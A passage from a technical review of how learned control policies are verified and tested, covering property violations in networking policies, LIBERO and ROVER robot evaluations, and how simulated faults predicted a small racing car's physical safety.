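| Aurora | Heavy data loss: eventually lower the rate | No violation up to 8 steps, then timeout |
| Pensieve | Fast downloads: eventually leave the lowest resolution | Violated for every length from 2 to 8 steps |
| Pensieve | Slow downloads: eventually avoid high resolutions | No violation from 2 to 8 steps |
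| DeepRM | Four rules on when to start a job or wait | Three violated |

(For DeepRM, Eliyahu and colleagues give the number of one rule as the proved one but describe another.)

Verification time grew steeply with the horizon, even for Aurora's tiny network. Checking its fourth property took seconds for up to three steps, hours for seven or eight, and more than a day for nine. Longer training would probably not have fixed Aurora's violations, because the properties it satisfied at the end already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the others never held. For Pensieve, the researchers suspect that the violations come from the reward, which penalizes interruptions much more than poor picture quality.

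These results apply to altered versions of the systems. Eliyahu and colleagues retrained Aurora with ReLU neurons because their verifier could not handle the original ones, and made the other two policies deterministic. Some of the real systems also have manual rules that override the network. The violations are good reasons to examine the original systems, but they do not prove that those systems fail.

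VNN-COMP's NN4Sys benchmark also covers video streaming, but only single decisions. According to Ladner and colleagues, its properties include monotonicity, which requires a larger output for a larger input. Its designers also simplified some applications, for example by training one large network to replace a database index's tree of small networks.

### Robot policies and the final state

Many recent robot policies take camera images and a written instruction as input, and are far larger than those in the studies above. Researchers usually test them by counting how often they succeed. The structure of LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, suits a benchmark family. One suite of ten tasks varies the layout, a second varies the objects and a third varies the goals. Another 100 tasks vary all three together.

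The three small suites let a designer see which kind of change causes problems. This is difficult with Safety Gym's levels. The large collection can reveal problems that arise only when changes are combined. But it also includes longer tasks, so a lower score there could also be due to task length.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, classes LIBERO's success test as a true-or-false check on the final state. A robot whose goal is to put a bowl on a plate can therefore pass even if it knocks over a glass on the way.

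*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such a test can miss. It checked rules about whole runs on 100 simulated runs of a small wheeled robot. After retraining, the robot reached its goal in 87 runs. It did so within the time limit in only 54, avoided lingering near obstacles in 67, and obeyed the rule against long, sharp turns in 36.

Like statistical model checking, ROVER needs only runs of the policy, and its conclusions are weaker than a proof. At 95% confidence, 100 runs without a violation would still allow a failure rate of about 3%. The best result in the study was 99 of 100 runs without a violation, for a rule that a driver in a racing game must return to the track soon after leaving it. That result allows a failure rate of up to 4.7% at the same confidence level.

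In the racing game, the track and conditions never changed, and the runs differed only because the policy acts partly at random. More runs of the same kind would therefore not cover new situations. Sakano and colleagues state that they do not address coverage or rare events.

They also tested the wheeled robot in a real room, at half speed. The retrained policy took a smoother path than the original but turned more often than in simulation. In the abstract, they report a 27% improvement on the real robot, but the only figures that match are from simulation, where compliance for sharp turns rose from 9% to 36%. They do not report how many physical runs they made.

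### Does a simple test predict the realistic result?

A direct answer requires testing the same policies in both settings, as the racing car study did. Ivanov and colleagues simulated four of their networks with five rays missing near the corner. The table compares the share of safe simulated runs with the physical results.

| Network | Simulated, five rays missing | Physical, surfaces covered | Physical, unmodified |
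|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 24% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 51% | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 75% | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The runs with covered surfaces did not reveal the first network's failures, whereas the simulation with missing rays ranked the networks in almost the same order as the unmodified hallway. A simple model can thus predict realistic behaviour if it contains the feature that causes the failures. However, the researchers chose this fault pattern after seeing the scans that led to crashes, so they reproduced a known result. Testing the model's predictions would require a hallway they had not yet driven in.

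Strip width may also help predict how safe a network is in practice. All five networks that Verisig proved with 0.5 cm strips were safe in nine of ten runs in the unmodified hallway. Of the two that needed 0.2 cm strips, one was safe in none of its ten runs and the other in two. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that networks needing narrow strips are more sensitive, which is plausible. But the first five networks were all trained with TD3 and the other two with DDPG, so the training algorithm could explain the whole difference.

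Akinwande and colleagues cite a 2026 study of two-armed robots by Ward and colleagues as evidence that failures found in a learned model of the environment carry over to real systems. Engineers can confirm such a failure by repeating it on the machine, but they have no equally simple way to confirm a proof.

These case studies do not show whether verifiers rank the same on realistic systems as on benchmarks. Verisig was not compared with another verifier on the racing car. On the braking task, the 2026 method beat the 2024 method on grey images. However, the published colour generator did not fit in the memory of the graphics processor that Akinwande and colleagues used, and the 2024 study reports no colour results at the same control rate.

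Akinwande and colleagues use their running times on grey images to predict how long the complete colour benchmark will take. Their method settled the first 80% of the grey-image cells in about 160 GPU-hours and needed another 880 for the rest. It has now settled just over 80% of the colour cells in 550 GPU-hours. If the pattern is the same, the complete colour benchmark will take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.
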